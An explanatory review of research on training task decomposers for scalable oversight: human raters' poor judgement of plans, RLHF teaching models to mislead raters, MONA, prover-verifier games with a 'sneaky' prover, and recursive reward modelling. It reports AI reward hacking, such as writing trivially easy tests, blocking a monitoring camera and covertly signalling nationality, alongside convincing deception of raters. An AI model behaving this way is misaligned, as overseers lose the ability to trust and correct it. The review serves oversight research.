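A narrow majority can have almost the same effect. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two breakdowns, any difference in reward gives advantages of +1 and −1. A slight preference that the reward model reproduces consistently can therefore push the decomposer as hard as a strong one.

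The case for ratings is mostly practical. A rater needs about a minute per pair, while Labiad and colleagues needed 1,024 attempts by a large model to score the hints for one problem. Ratings also work on tasks with no known answer, which outcome rewards can't handle. And some faults are easy to see. When GPT-5-mini split a question about deception into subtasks on gardening, a person could have rejected the list at a glance.

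### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Comparing two breakdowns is harder when both look reasonable. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which of two such plans will help them more in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. In an interface they built, called Planorama, 126 users answered 300 questions, which were either math word problems or trivia questions that required combining several facts. Four language models wrote the plans, two per question, and were told to vary the strategy and number of steps and never to reveal an answer or sub-answer.

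Each user first saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. The interface then showed them one of the two plans at random, one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for mathematics questions and a search tool for trivia. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

Skilled users can succeed with a bad plan, so Balepur and colleagues estimated skill and difficulty together, using a method from educational testing. If user $j$ has skill $\theta_j$ and a question with a particular plan has difficulty $\beta_i$, the chance of a correct first answer is

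$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ describes how sharply success depends on skill. The same $\theta_j$ and $\beta_i$ also predict how long correct answers take. Of two plans for one question, the more helpful is the one with the lower difficulty.

The table shows how often different predictors picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would score 50%.

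| Predictor | Mathematics (%) | Trivia (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful to users | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Six existing reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0 | 50.7–53.3 |

With about 150 questions in each domain, the standard error is around four percentage points, so neither user-preference figure is clearly better than guessing. Programmers who chose intuitively between solutions that had been broken into parts also did no better than chance.

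The true agreement is probably somewhat higher than these figures. Each pair of plans received about 19 votes, so the majority preference is fairly well measured, but each plan was executed only about seven times. Some plans must have been labelled more helpful by chance, so even a perfect predictor would have scored well below 100%.

Another comparison in the study avoids this problem because it doesn't require a label for each plan. The interface assigned plans at random, so some users worked with the plan they had picked and others with the one they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This also rules out the explanation that different plans suit different people and each person knows which one suits them.

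Users could usually recognize a clearly bad plan. The study included checks in which one of the two plans was clearly incorrect, as well as checks that users were following instructions, and only seven users failed. So ratings are probably most informative early in training, when a decomposer still produces some obviously bad breakdowns. Later, when a competent model produces all the candidates and they resemble one another, raters face the kind of choice on which Planorama's users did little better than chance.

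Reward models do worse when the solver is a model. All six reward models agreed with users' preferences more than half the time, but they picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35–43% of the time. Training a decomposer on one of these scores could therefore make the solver less successful than choosing plans at random would.

### What users liked in a plan

Balepur and colleagues then tried to predict preferences from simple features of the plans. Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they preferred plans with repetitive wording, such as "find x, find y", which may look more structured. These features explained only 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences, but 37–58% of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, which suggests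 that an automatic judge can depend on surface features much more than people do.

The same features explained none of the variation in how much plans helped in mathematics, and only about 5% of it in trivia. Shorter plans made no measurable difference in mathematics but did help in trivia, so preferring them wasn't always a mistake.

The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Three of them show different ways to go wrong:

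- One question gave a basketball player's total of 345 points over 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game, and asked for her average number of three-pointers. The first plan worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The second converted to one game at the start: $345/15 = 23$ points, minus 4 and 10, leaves 9, or three three-pointers. Most users picked the first, perhaps because it was more familiar. Only 30% answered correctly with it, against 100% with the second.
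- For a question about Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told users to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second wording, but five of them typed it into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page about *John Carter*.
- One mathematics plan had a neat structure but led to a wrong answer. The other was right but ended with a redundant instruction to round. Every user picked the first.

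In the first two cases, both plans were valid, and the problems appeared only when people used them. Similarly, among 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most failed because the user or the agent carried out correct steps badly. A rater who checks each step for correctness would miss these problems, because they concern whether the subtasks are *solvable* for a particular solver.

Planorama's questions were short enough for users to work through in three minutes, and the plans were meant for solving, not checking. Judging a breakdown of a sixty-page contract is presumably harder. Professional raters might do better than students and forum users, but unlike most raters, Planorama's users regularly tried out plans and saw how well they worked.

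### Trust in flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked people about one plan at a time. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the plans were flawed. The 248 participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, and about half of them could edit the plans first.

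Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the plan and the group. Their trust averaged about 87% for both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones. Across all participants, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.056.

Some of that trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan can still work. The assistant carried out the flawed credit card plan correctly in roughly three quarters of cases. The currency task gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into a single step. The assistant turned each step into exactly one action, so it always missed a transaction and failed the task. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants, but 80–89% of them still trusted the plan. The plan mentioned everything the user had asked for, so participants could see the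 fault only by thinking about how the assistant would execute it.

Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. In the currency task, 10–13% of runs now succeeded. But participants also edited the three correct plans, and on average made each one worse. One person wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". The study used crowdworkers and an old model. Today's models would make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain, and may make them less careful.

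Experts can also misjudge plans before anyone carries them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and others by a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after execution for the model's ideas than for the human ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. It also reports that the model's ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness before execution, at 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, at 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. A decomposer trained on the scores given before execution would have learned to write more like the model.

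### When a model trains on approval

In all these studies, people judged plans that nobody had optimised to please them. Training a model on people's judgements pushes it towards the plans they overrate. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), but a later re-examination undermines much of it.

One study trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Its reward came from a model trained either on general chat preferences or on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how human raters checked programs. People then judged the outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten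 for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. On story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence. The change in the programs is more relevant to decomposition. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, the untrained model put the core of its solution in a separate function, where raters could easily find the error. The trained model wrote the whole solution as nested loops, which passed every test the raters tried.

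Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. It cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the story at all, so it had no way to check whether an answer was correct. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The programming task limited each program to 384 tokens, which might itself explain the denser code.

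Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original sign of reward hacking, a rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared. The sign was still absent when they cut the story again but kept the other changes, although accuracy then barely rose above guessing. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

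So the large numbers in the original experiment are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The corrected run supports preference-based rewards, because it shows that training on preferences can make a model more accurate if the judge can see the relevant evidence and being right is the easiest way to get its preference. But in scalable oversight, the overseer often can't read or understand all the evidence. The original experiment doesn't represent that case well either, because the model being trained also lacked the evidence. A fairer test would give the model the whole story and the judge only part of it.

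There is other evidence that answers can get more approval while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead.

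Giving raters more time to investigate may not solve this. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a second study, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

### Shorter and more familiar lists

The same pressure could reshape breakdowns without any one change looking like an attempt to mislead. The third subtask in the better contract breakdown, writing out the definitions, looks like clerical work. Suppose the reward model has learned that raters slightly prefer shorter lists, so removing a subtask adds 0.3 to the score and the model predicts that about 57% of raters would prefer the version without the third subtask. Training makes that version more likely, and the overseer loses the one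 sub-answer that would have shown a late payment counts as a Service Event.

If people keep preferring short lists, the decomposer could end up producing just a summary and a verdict, which the overseer can hardly check.

A preference for familiar methods would instead favor the clause-by-clause list, which resembles an ordinary legal checklist, can repeat the words of the original question in every subtask, and hardly varies in wording. But the list is long, so this preference conflicts with the one for short breakdowns, and it isn't clear in advance which would have more influence. Neither preference gives the decomposer a reason to keep the subtask on definitions.

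Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this. If raters chose at random, their errors would cancel out over thousands of comparisons, which would slow training but not misdirect it. But if raters share a preference for short or familiar lists, more votes only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. A better question, such as which breakdown would make a wrong answer easier to notice, might help, but when Planorama asked users which plan would help them, they couldn't tell.

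### Approval before the results

A decomposer can also earn reward by choosing subtasks that later make a bad final answer easier to accept. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to remove this incentive.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step $t$ learns to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it can expect later:

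$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T\right].$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. A step that sets up a later trick gets no extra reward if the trick works.

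Suppose the first step is choosing a breakdown and the second is answering the contract question. The acceptance and approval figures below are invented, and the acceptance figures are the same as in the earlier example.

| Breakdown | Approval in advance | Final answer accepted | Ordinary total | MONA reward for the breakdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause by clause | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 0.60 |
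| Limits, exceptions, definitions, triggers | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training favours the list because hiding errors leads to a higher reward at the second step. MONA favours the better breakdown, even though the overseer is no better at spotting errors in the final answer.

One of the experiments has almost this structure. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained using MONA with the same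 scores, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the good tests. These results come from ten training runs per method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

MONA doesn't help with tricks that need only one step, such as putting the answer in the breakdown or winning approval by making it look neat, because the reward comes immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. If the overseer in the table gave the familiar list 0.75 in advance instead of 0.60, MONA would train the decomposer to produce it.

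### The cost of poor foresight

Under MONA, a useful step gets no approval if the overseer doesn't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. In the contract example, the overseer could also fail to approve the subtask of writing out definitions, because its value becomes clear only after someone has found the trap.

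One experiment measured the effect of worse foresight in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can also block a camera and push in two. With accurate approval, MONA taught the intended behaviour. With noisier approval, the agent solved the task less consistently. Letting it optimise over more future steps prevented this, but made it more likely to block the camera.

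In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with a learned one in the same environment. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval never did and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera either, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That result comes from a very short training run, so the agent may not have learned much yet, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

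MONA therefore depends on the kind of judgement that people made badly in Planorama. Balepur and colleagues conclude that developers should base feedback on what happens when people use a plan, while Farquhar and colleagues warn against letting approval depend on outcomes. A loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports their warning. One step rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a later step used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. When approval for the first step came from running a frozen copy of the decision-maker, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite.

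One possible compromise is to use outcomes to train the overseer rather than to reward the run that produced them. People could carry out a sample of breakdowns, learn which kinds help, and then approve new ones in advance. In Heath's learned approval, which works roughly this way, two classifiers trained on recorded behaviour predict how likely an action is to lead to the intended result or to cheating. But somebody first had to label the recorded runs correctly, which is easy when cheating means blocking a camera and much harder when it means leaving a question out of a contract review.

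## Measuring how much a breakdown helps a checker

A developer can have people use breakdowns and record how well they do, since people judge breakdowns badly before using them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) turned this into a score in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, a separate paper from their RLHF experiment. They start with a complete but buggy program written by a model. The decomposer rewrites the program as several short functions, each with a description of its subtask, and a person then repairs it. The breakdown's *assistive value* measures how well and how fast the person makes the repair.

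### Quality over time

If $A_d$ is the decomposed program and $A_d^t$ is the version the person has after $t$ minutes of work, the assistive value is

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt.$$

Here $\text{eval}$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes and $T$ is the time limit. $\eta$ is the area under the curve of pass rate against time.

Suppose $T$ is 60 minutes and the program passes 40% of its tests at the start. With breakdown A, the person spends 40 minutes working out what is wrong and then raises the pass rate to 90%. With breakdown B, the person reaches 80% after 10 minutes and gets no further.

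$$\eta_A = 0.4 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 20 = 34$$

$$\eta_B = 0.4 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 50 = 44$$

B scores higher even though it leads to a worse program. A would overtake B only if the time limit exceeded 160 minutes. Neither program passes every test, so a measure that counted only fully working programs would give both zero.

Rewarding speed could do real harm in the contract example. Suppose a reviewer has to find ten planted flaws, one of them ruinous. With the clause-by-clause list, the reviewer finds the nine minor flaws in 10 minutes but never finds the ruinous one, which gives $0.9 \times 50 = 45$. With the breakdown into limits, exceptions, definitions and triggers, the reviewer finds all ten in 20 minutes, which gives $1.0 \times 40 = 40$, so the list scores higher. If the ruinous flaw carried half the weight in $\text{eval}$, the list would score only $0.5 \times 50 = 25$, below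 the other breakdown's 40. The measure therefore depends on how well the developer judges which errors matter.

The area also includes the program's quality before anyone edits it, so a decomposer could raise its score by fixing the bug itself. Wen and colleagues prevented this by accepting a decomposed program only if it gave the same outputs on the tests as the original, which meant any gain had to come from the person's work.

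### Learning from real repairs

The method has four steps:

1. Several language models write five breakdowns of each faulty program.
2. Programmers repair the decomposed programs. The researchers compute each breakdown's assistive value, and the programmers write down how it helped or hindered them.
3. The researchers pair up breakdowns with very different assistive values whose written comments explain the difference.
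4. GPT-4 reads these pairs as examples in its prompt. It criticises a new breakdown, rewrites it to meet the criticism, and ranks the candidates to choose the final one.

The final prompts used only five pairs, and no model's parameters changed.

To test the result, Wen and colleagues recruited 30 programmers for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists, and the other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. They repaired programs GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems, none of which it had fully solved. With the learned breakdowns, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, up from 30.0% with the original programs, and experts repaired 90%, up from 56.7%. Non-experts with the breakdowns did about as well as experts without them. The breakdowns also cut the time non-experts took to reach an average pass rate of 68%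 from 40 minutes to 12.

The gains were largest on problems that had taken non-experts more than 40 minutes and small on those that had taken less than 25. Some of that pattern is probably chance, since a problem that took one person unusually long will tend to go faster the next time. The paper is also inconsistent about time. Its instructions let programmers stop after 30 minutes, but its results include repairs that took at least 68 or 74 minutes.

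Wen and colleagues also tried a simple rule that put every loop and every if-statement into its own function. This produced the most functions and the lowest score on a standard measure of code complexity, but it helped people only a little, much less than the learned breakdowns did. The learned breakdowns had fewer and slightly more complex parts, which suggests that where the code is split matters more than how small the pieces are.

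A good breakdown can expose a wrong assumption. In one example, a program had to work out the state of a set of doors that affect one another. The decomposer split the program into a function that toggles the doors and another that toggles a single door. This made it obvious that the program treated each door independently, and programmers found the bug directly. As in the clause-by-clause review, each part was fine but the interaction was missing. The fault became visible here because the breakdown showed how an existing answer worked. If a decomposer splits a task before anyone has answered it, there is no answer to expose, and the decomposer's own assumptions shape the answer instead.

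### Predicting help without doing the repair

In the comparison most relevant to training a decomposer, Wen and colleagues used pairs of breakdowns whose assistive value they already knew from real repairs. They asked three programmers which breakdown in each pair would help more, without having them do the repair, and took the majority answer. They gave models the same task.

| Predictor | Picked the breakdown with the higher assistive value (%) |
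| --- | --- |
| Programmers' intuition | 49.5 |
| Lower code complexity | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 54.3 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples of real repairs | 62.5 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.7 |
| GPT-4, with examples of real repairs | 78.1 |

The programmers did no better than chance. Noise in the measurements can't fully explain this, because GPT-4 got 78.1% right when scored against the same measurements. The examples can't fully explain it either, because GPT-4 beat the programmers even without them. But after people had done the repairs, they rated the learned breakdowns as much more helpful than the others in a survey.

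This suggests a way to train a decomposer when people can't judge breakdowns. The developer would measure some real repairs, train a model to predict assistive value, and use its predictions as the reward. Wen and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as future work but didn't try it, so nobody knows how accurate the predictor would stay during training. A predictor that is right 78% of the time on ordinary breakdowns could do much worse on breakdowns from a model trained to score well on it.

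Skipping the predictor would be expensive. Suppose each training step used 64 programs with eight breakdowns of each, and every repair took 40 minutes. One step would then take about 340 hours of work, which would cost about $10,000 at the study's rate of $30 an hour. Two hundred steps would cost about $2 million and provide only one noisy measurement per breakdown.

### What the repair study leaves open

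The programmers had help that an overseer usually lacks. They could submit their code to unit tests, which served as ground truth, and stop once it passed. They also knew that each program was faulty, so the study measured how well people fix a known error, while the harder problem in oversight is often noticing an error in the first place. The bugs were also ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and GPT-4 had no incentive to hide anything.

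The models are now old, and a current model would solve many of these problems outright. No direct replication with newer models or harder programs seems to exist. Planorama also found that users' preferences were close to chance, which gives the result on intuition some independent support, but the large gains in repair come from one study with 30 problems.

In the most similar later experiment with people, Xu and colleagues had members of the public answer subtasks written by GPT-5-mini. Besides the gains and the failure on deception described earlier, they found that accuracy fell by 41.7 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The participants probably couldn't answer the scientific subtasks any better than the whole question. This figure is based on few questions, as are the study's other figures for single datasets. But it fits the general point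 that a breakdown's value depends on who has to use it, so a score measured with olympiad medallists may not apply to anyone else.

Xu and colleagues also tested a different kind of help, showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. A measure that averages both kinds of question could therefore reward help that mostly leads people to agree with the model. Measuring help only on wrong answers, as in the repair study, avoids this problem.

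### A small model in place of the person

A weaker model is much cheaper than a person and can check millions of answers. The repair study gave some evidence that breakdowns which help people also help models. When GPT-3.5 judged whether GPT-4's programs were correct, its accuracy on one problem set rose from 6.1% with the original programs to 22.4% with the learned breakdowns. But most of the programs were wrong, so a judge could also have improved its score just by rejecting more of them.

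Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a small model as the checker throughout training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The aim is for the prover's solutions to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
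- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it.

Training for soundness uses a prover with two roles, set by its prompt. In both roles it is trained to convince the verifier, with correct solutions as the *helpful* prover and with wrong ones as the *sneaky* prover. The sneaky prover supplies convincing wrong answers, which a test of checkability needs and ordinary training rarely provides.

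In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. Both models start afresh in the next round, and only the solutions carry over.

Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score in its batch. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or wrong and the prover is sneaky. The reward that worked best was

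$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The table gives invented scores for four solutions, with the reward each would earn in either role.

| Solution | Verifier's score | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
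| Correct | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Correct | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the helpful prover's correct solution didn't convince the verifier, so it is penalized as much as a wrong one. The prover therefore has to avoid methods that the small verifier can't follow, even when they work.

### What happened when people checked the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

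With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. The game therefore made solutions correct more often while keeping them about as easy to check as before training. But the prover reached only about 60% accuracy on the benchmark, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

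The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, which Kirchner and colleagues present as one of their main results. But it comes from a pilot that they themselves call potentially flawed. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their accuracy.

If the fall is real, it would suggest that small models and people miss similar errors, which supports using small models in place of people. But it would also mean that the game protects only the verifier, because the verifier trains on each new batch of tricks, while the person who later reads the output has never seen them. The game also leaves the developer with a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions.

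The game worked when the verifier had used between roughly a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor settings as the cause, but it makes sense that a checker has to be weak enough to need clear reasoning and strong enough to follow it.

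The game let the prover lay out its solution in any form, so it didn't specifically train a decomposer. A version for breakdowns would have a helpful decomposer that breaks down correct answers and a sneaky one that breaks down wrong ones. For the contract, the sneaky decomposer would presumably find the clause-by-clause list, since it makes "no harmful clause" look well supported. The verifier would then have to learn that such a list is weak evidence, and the helpful decomposer would earn more reward by adding the subtask on definitions. This version would still need contracts with known answers, because the game uses ground truth to reward both roles and to train the verifier.

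### Avoiding the loss of correctness

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* separates solving from rewriting, which is one way to keep solutions checkable without losing accuracy. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution and has to keep its answer. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. The paper's version of the ordinary prover-verifier game scored only 22.3%.

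That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the original experiment, and the paper notes that its prover wrote its proof without reasoning first. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. But Wen and colleagues saw a milder form of the same conflict. When GPT-4 wrote decomposed programs from the start, its average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 37.4%, so they had it solve first and decompose afterwards.

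Translating risks making a wrong answer more convincing. The paper's reward partly addresses this. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average gets a negative reward, which is lower the more convincing the translation is. However, any translation that is less convincing than average gets a flat −2. With four translations per problem, as in the experiments, the reward for a more convincing translation never falls as low as −2, so the translator still does better by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

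In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extend the games to protocols in which a weak verifier interacts with one or more untrusted provers. They test these protocols on a toy problem and on checking code.

### Handing over half-finished work

Another group of methods tests whether a weaker model can continue a stronger model's reasoning. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) introduced this for language models, and Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied it to longer mathematical reasoning. Two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model write each solution together, with a coin toss before each word to choose which copy writes it. If the final answer is right, training reinforces the words written by one copy, the senior, while the other copy, the junior, never changes. The senior therefore does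 best by reasoning in a way that the junior can continue from any point.

In the test, the two models took turns writing whole steps of solutions to competition problems. Their score was the share of problems they solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training of the senior | Alone (%) | With the junior (%) | Share kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3 |
| Tandem | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8 |

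Tandem training thus barely reduced accuracy, but the benefit was also small. The 2.3-point difference with the junior is about the size of the standard error of either figure. The junior was only as weak as the senior had been before training, so the gap between them was much smaller than the gap between a frontier model and a lay reviewer. Jiao and colleagues point out that success doesn't prove the junior understood anything, because it may have corrected errors or partly solved the problem itself. Since no model plays a sneaky role, the training doesn't reward making wrong answers easy to catch.

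*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a similar reward. It cuts off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gives that model a bonus if another model can finish the reasoning correctly.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used the same idea in a measure that closely resembles assistive value. They give a weak model the first 2% of a stronger model's reasoning, then 4%, and so on up to 100%, and record how often it reaches the right answer at each point. *Transfer utility* is the average of these success rates. It is again an area under a curve, with the share of the reasoning shown instead of the minutes worked.

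Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that training for correct answers doesn't produce this kind of help by itself. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came second to last on transfer utility. Stating the answer early would raise a model's score, just as leaking the answer would raise a breakdown's, but the ranking stayed similar when they counted only the reasoning before the answer appeared.

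Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning that is easy to continue is easy to check. A weak model judged complete solutions, some with errors that a larger model had planted. On mathematics, its warnings were much more reliable for models with high transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. They think this is because a weak checker can redo a calculation but can't work out a scientific fact it hasn't learned. Contract review involves both kinds of checking. A weak model could confirm that a definition matches clause 1, but it may not be able to predict how a court would read it.

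### Where models and people part ways

None of these later methods has been tested with people, and what helps a model doesn't always help a person. In Planorama, the plans that worked best for an AI agent were not reliably the ones that helped users. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) found a clearer difference after training four small models on different kinds of written reasoning. Long traces from the model DeepSeek R1 produced the best accuracy in three of the four. But when 100 people each rated one kind of reasoning, those traces were rated the hardest to follow. Short, verified explanations got the best ratings and helped the models least. The study shows that a model can learn well from text that people find exhausting, but it is only indirect evidence against using models as checkers, because it tested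 learning from reasoning rather than checking it and relied on people's ratings.

The grade-school maths result is therefore the main direct evidence that training against a small model helps people, and it comes from short problems that most adults can solve. On harder material, the repair study suggests a safer use of models. GPT-4 was better at predicting which breakdowns would help people when it had seen records of real repairs, and a developer can test such predictions against new repairs. A developer who relied on a small checker alone would have no such warning when what helps the checker began to differ from what helps people. They would still have to pay people to repair or check a sample of the breakdowns throughout training, especially the newest ones, which are the most likely to exploit the checker's errors about what helps people.

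## Recursive reward modelling and learned evaluation criteria

A person who can't tell a good breakdown from a bad one might be able to with help from other models. They could ask one model which clauses a breakdown overlooks and another whether the solver can handle each subtask, then use the answers to rate the breakdown. These helpers must also be trained, and *recursive reward modelling* is a proposal for how to do it.

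Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from ordinary reward modelling, where a reward model learns from a person's feedback and an agent trains on its scores. For tasks that people can't evaluate alone, they add a chain of helpers:

1. A person judges the work of an agent $A_1$ unaided, on a task simple enough for that. $A_1$ trains on this feedback.
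2. $A_1$ then helps the person judge a harder task, and the assisted feedback trains $A_2$.
3. The process repeats, with $A_{k-1}$ always helping the person judge the work of $A_k$.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a draft properly means reading all of it, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

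Leike and colleagues call this a form of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. The person splits the *evaluation* of the task, whereas in iterated amplification they split the task itself. Here the agent can do the task in any way that earns a good evaluation.

### Rating one contract breakdown

Suppose the decomposer is $A_3$, it has proposed the clause-by-clause list, and a person has to score that list. They would probably want answers to questions like these:

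- Which passages affect each other but never appear in the same subtask?
- Which subtasks is this solver likely to get wrong?
- Does any subtask state as fact something it ought to ask?
- If the final answer were wrong, which sub-answer would show it?

A good answer to the question about passages would show that the list of subtasks is inadequate, because clauses 1, 9 and 31 interact and no subtask considers them together. $A_2$ is the helper that finds such interactions. To train it, the person has to rate its lists of interacting passages. They can check each listed pair by reading the two passages side by side, but they can't tell which pairs are missing. So $A_1$ searches for missing pairs, and the person trains $A_1$ by judging one pair at a time. The person can answer a question like "Does clause 31 change what clause 9 means?" unaided, so training $A_1$ requires no further helper.

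Leike and colleagues compare this to a logical formula with alternating quantifiers:

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y).$$

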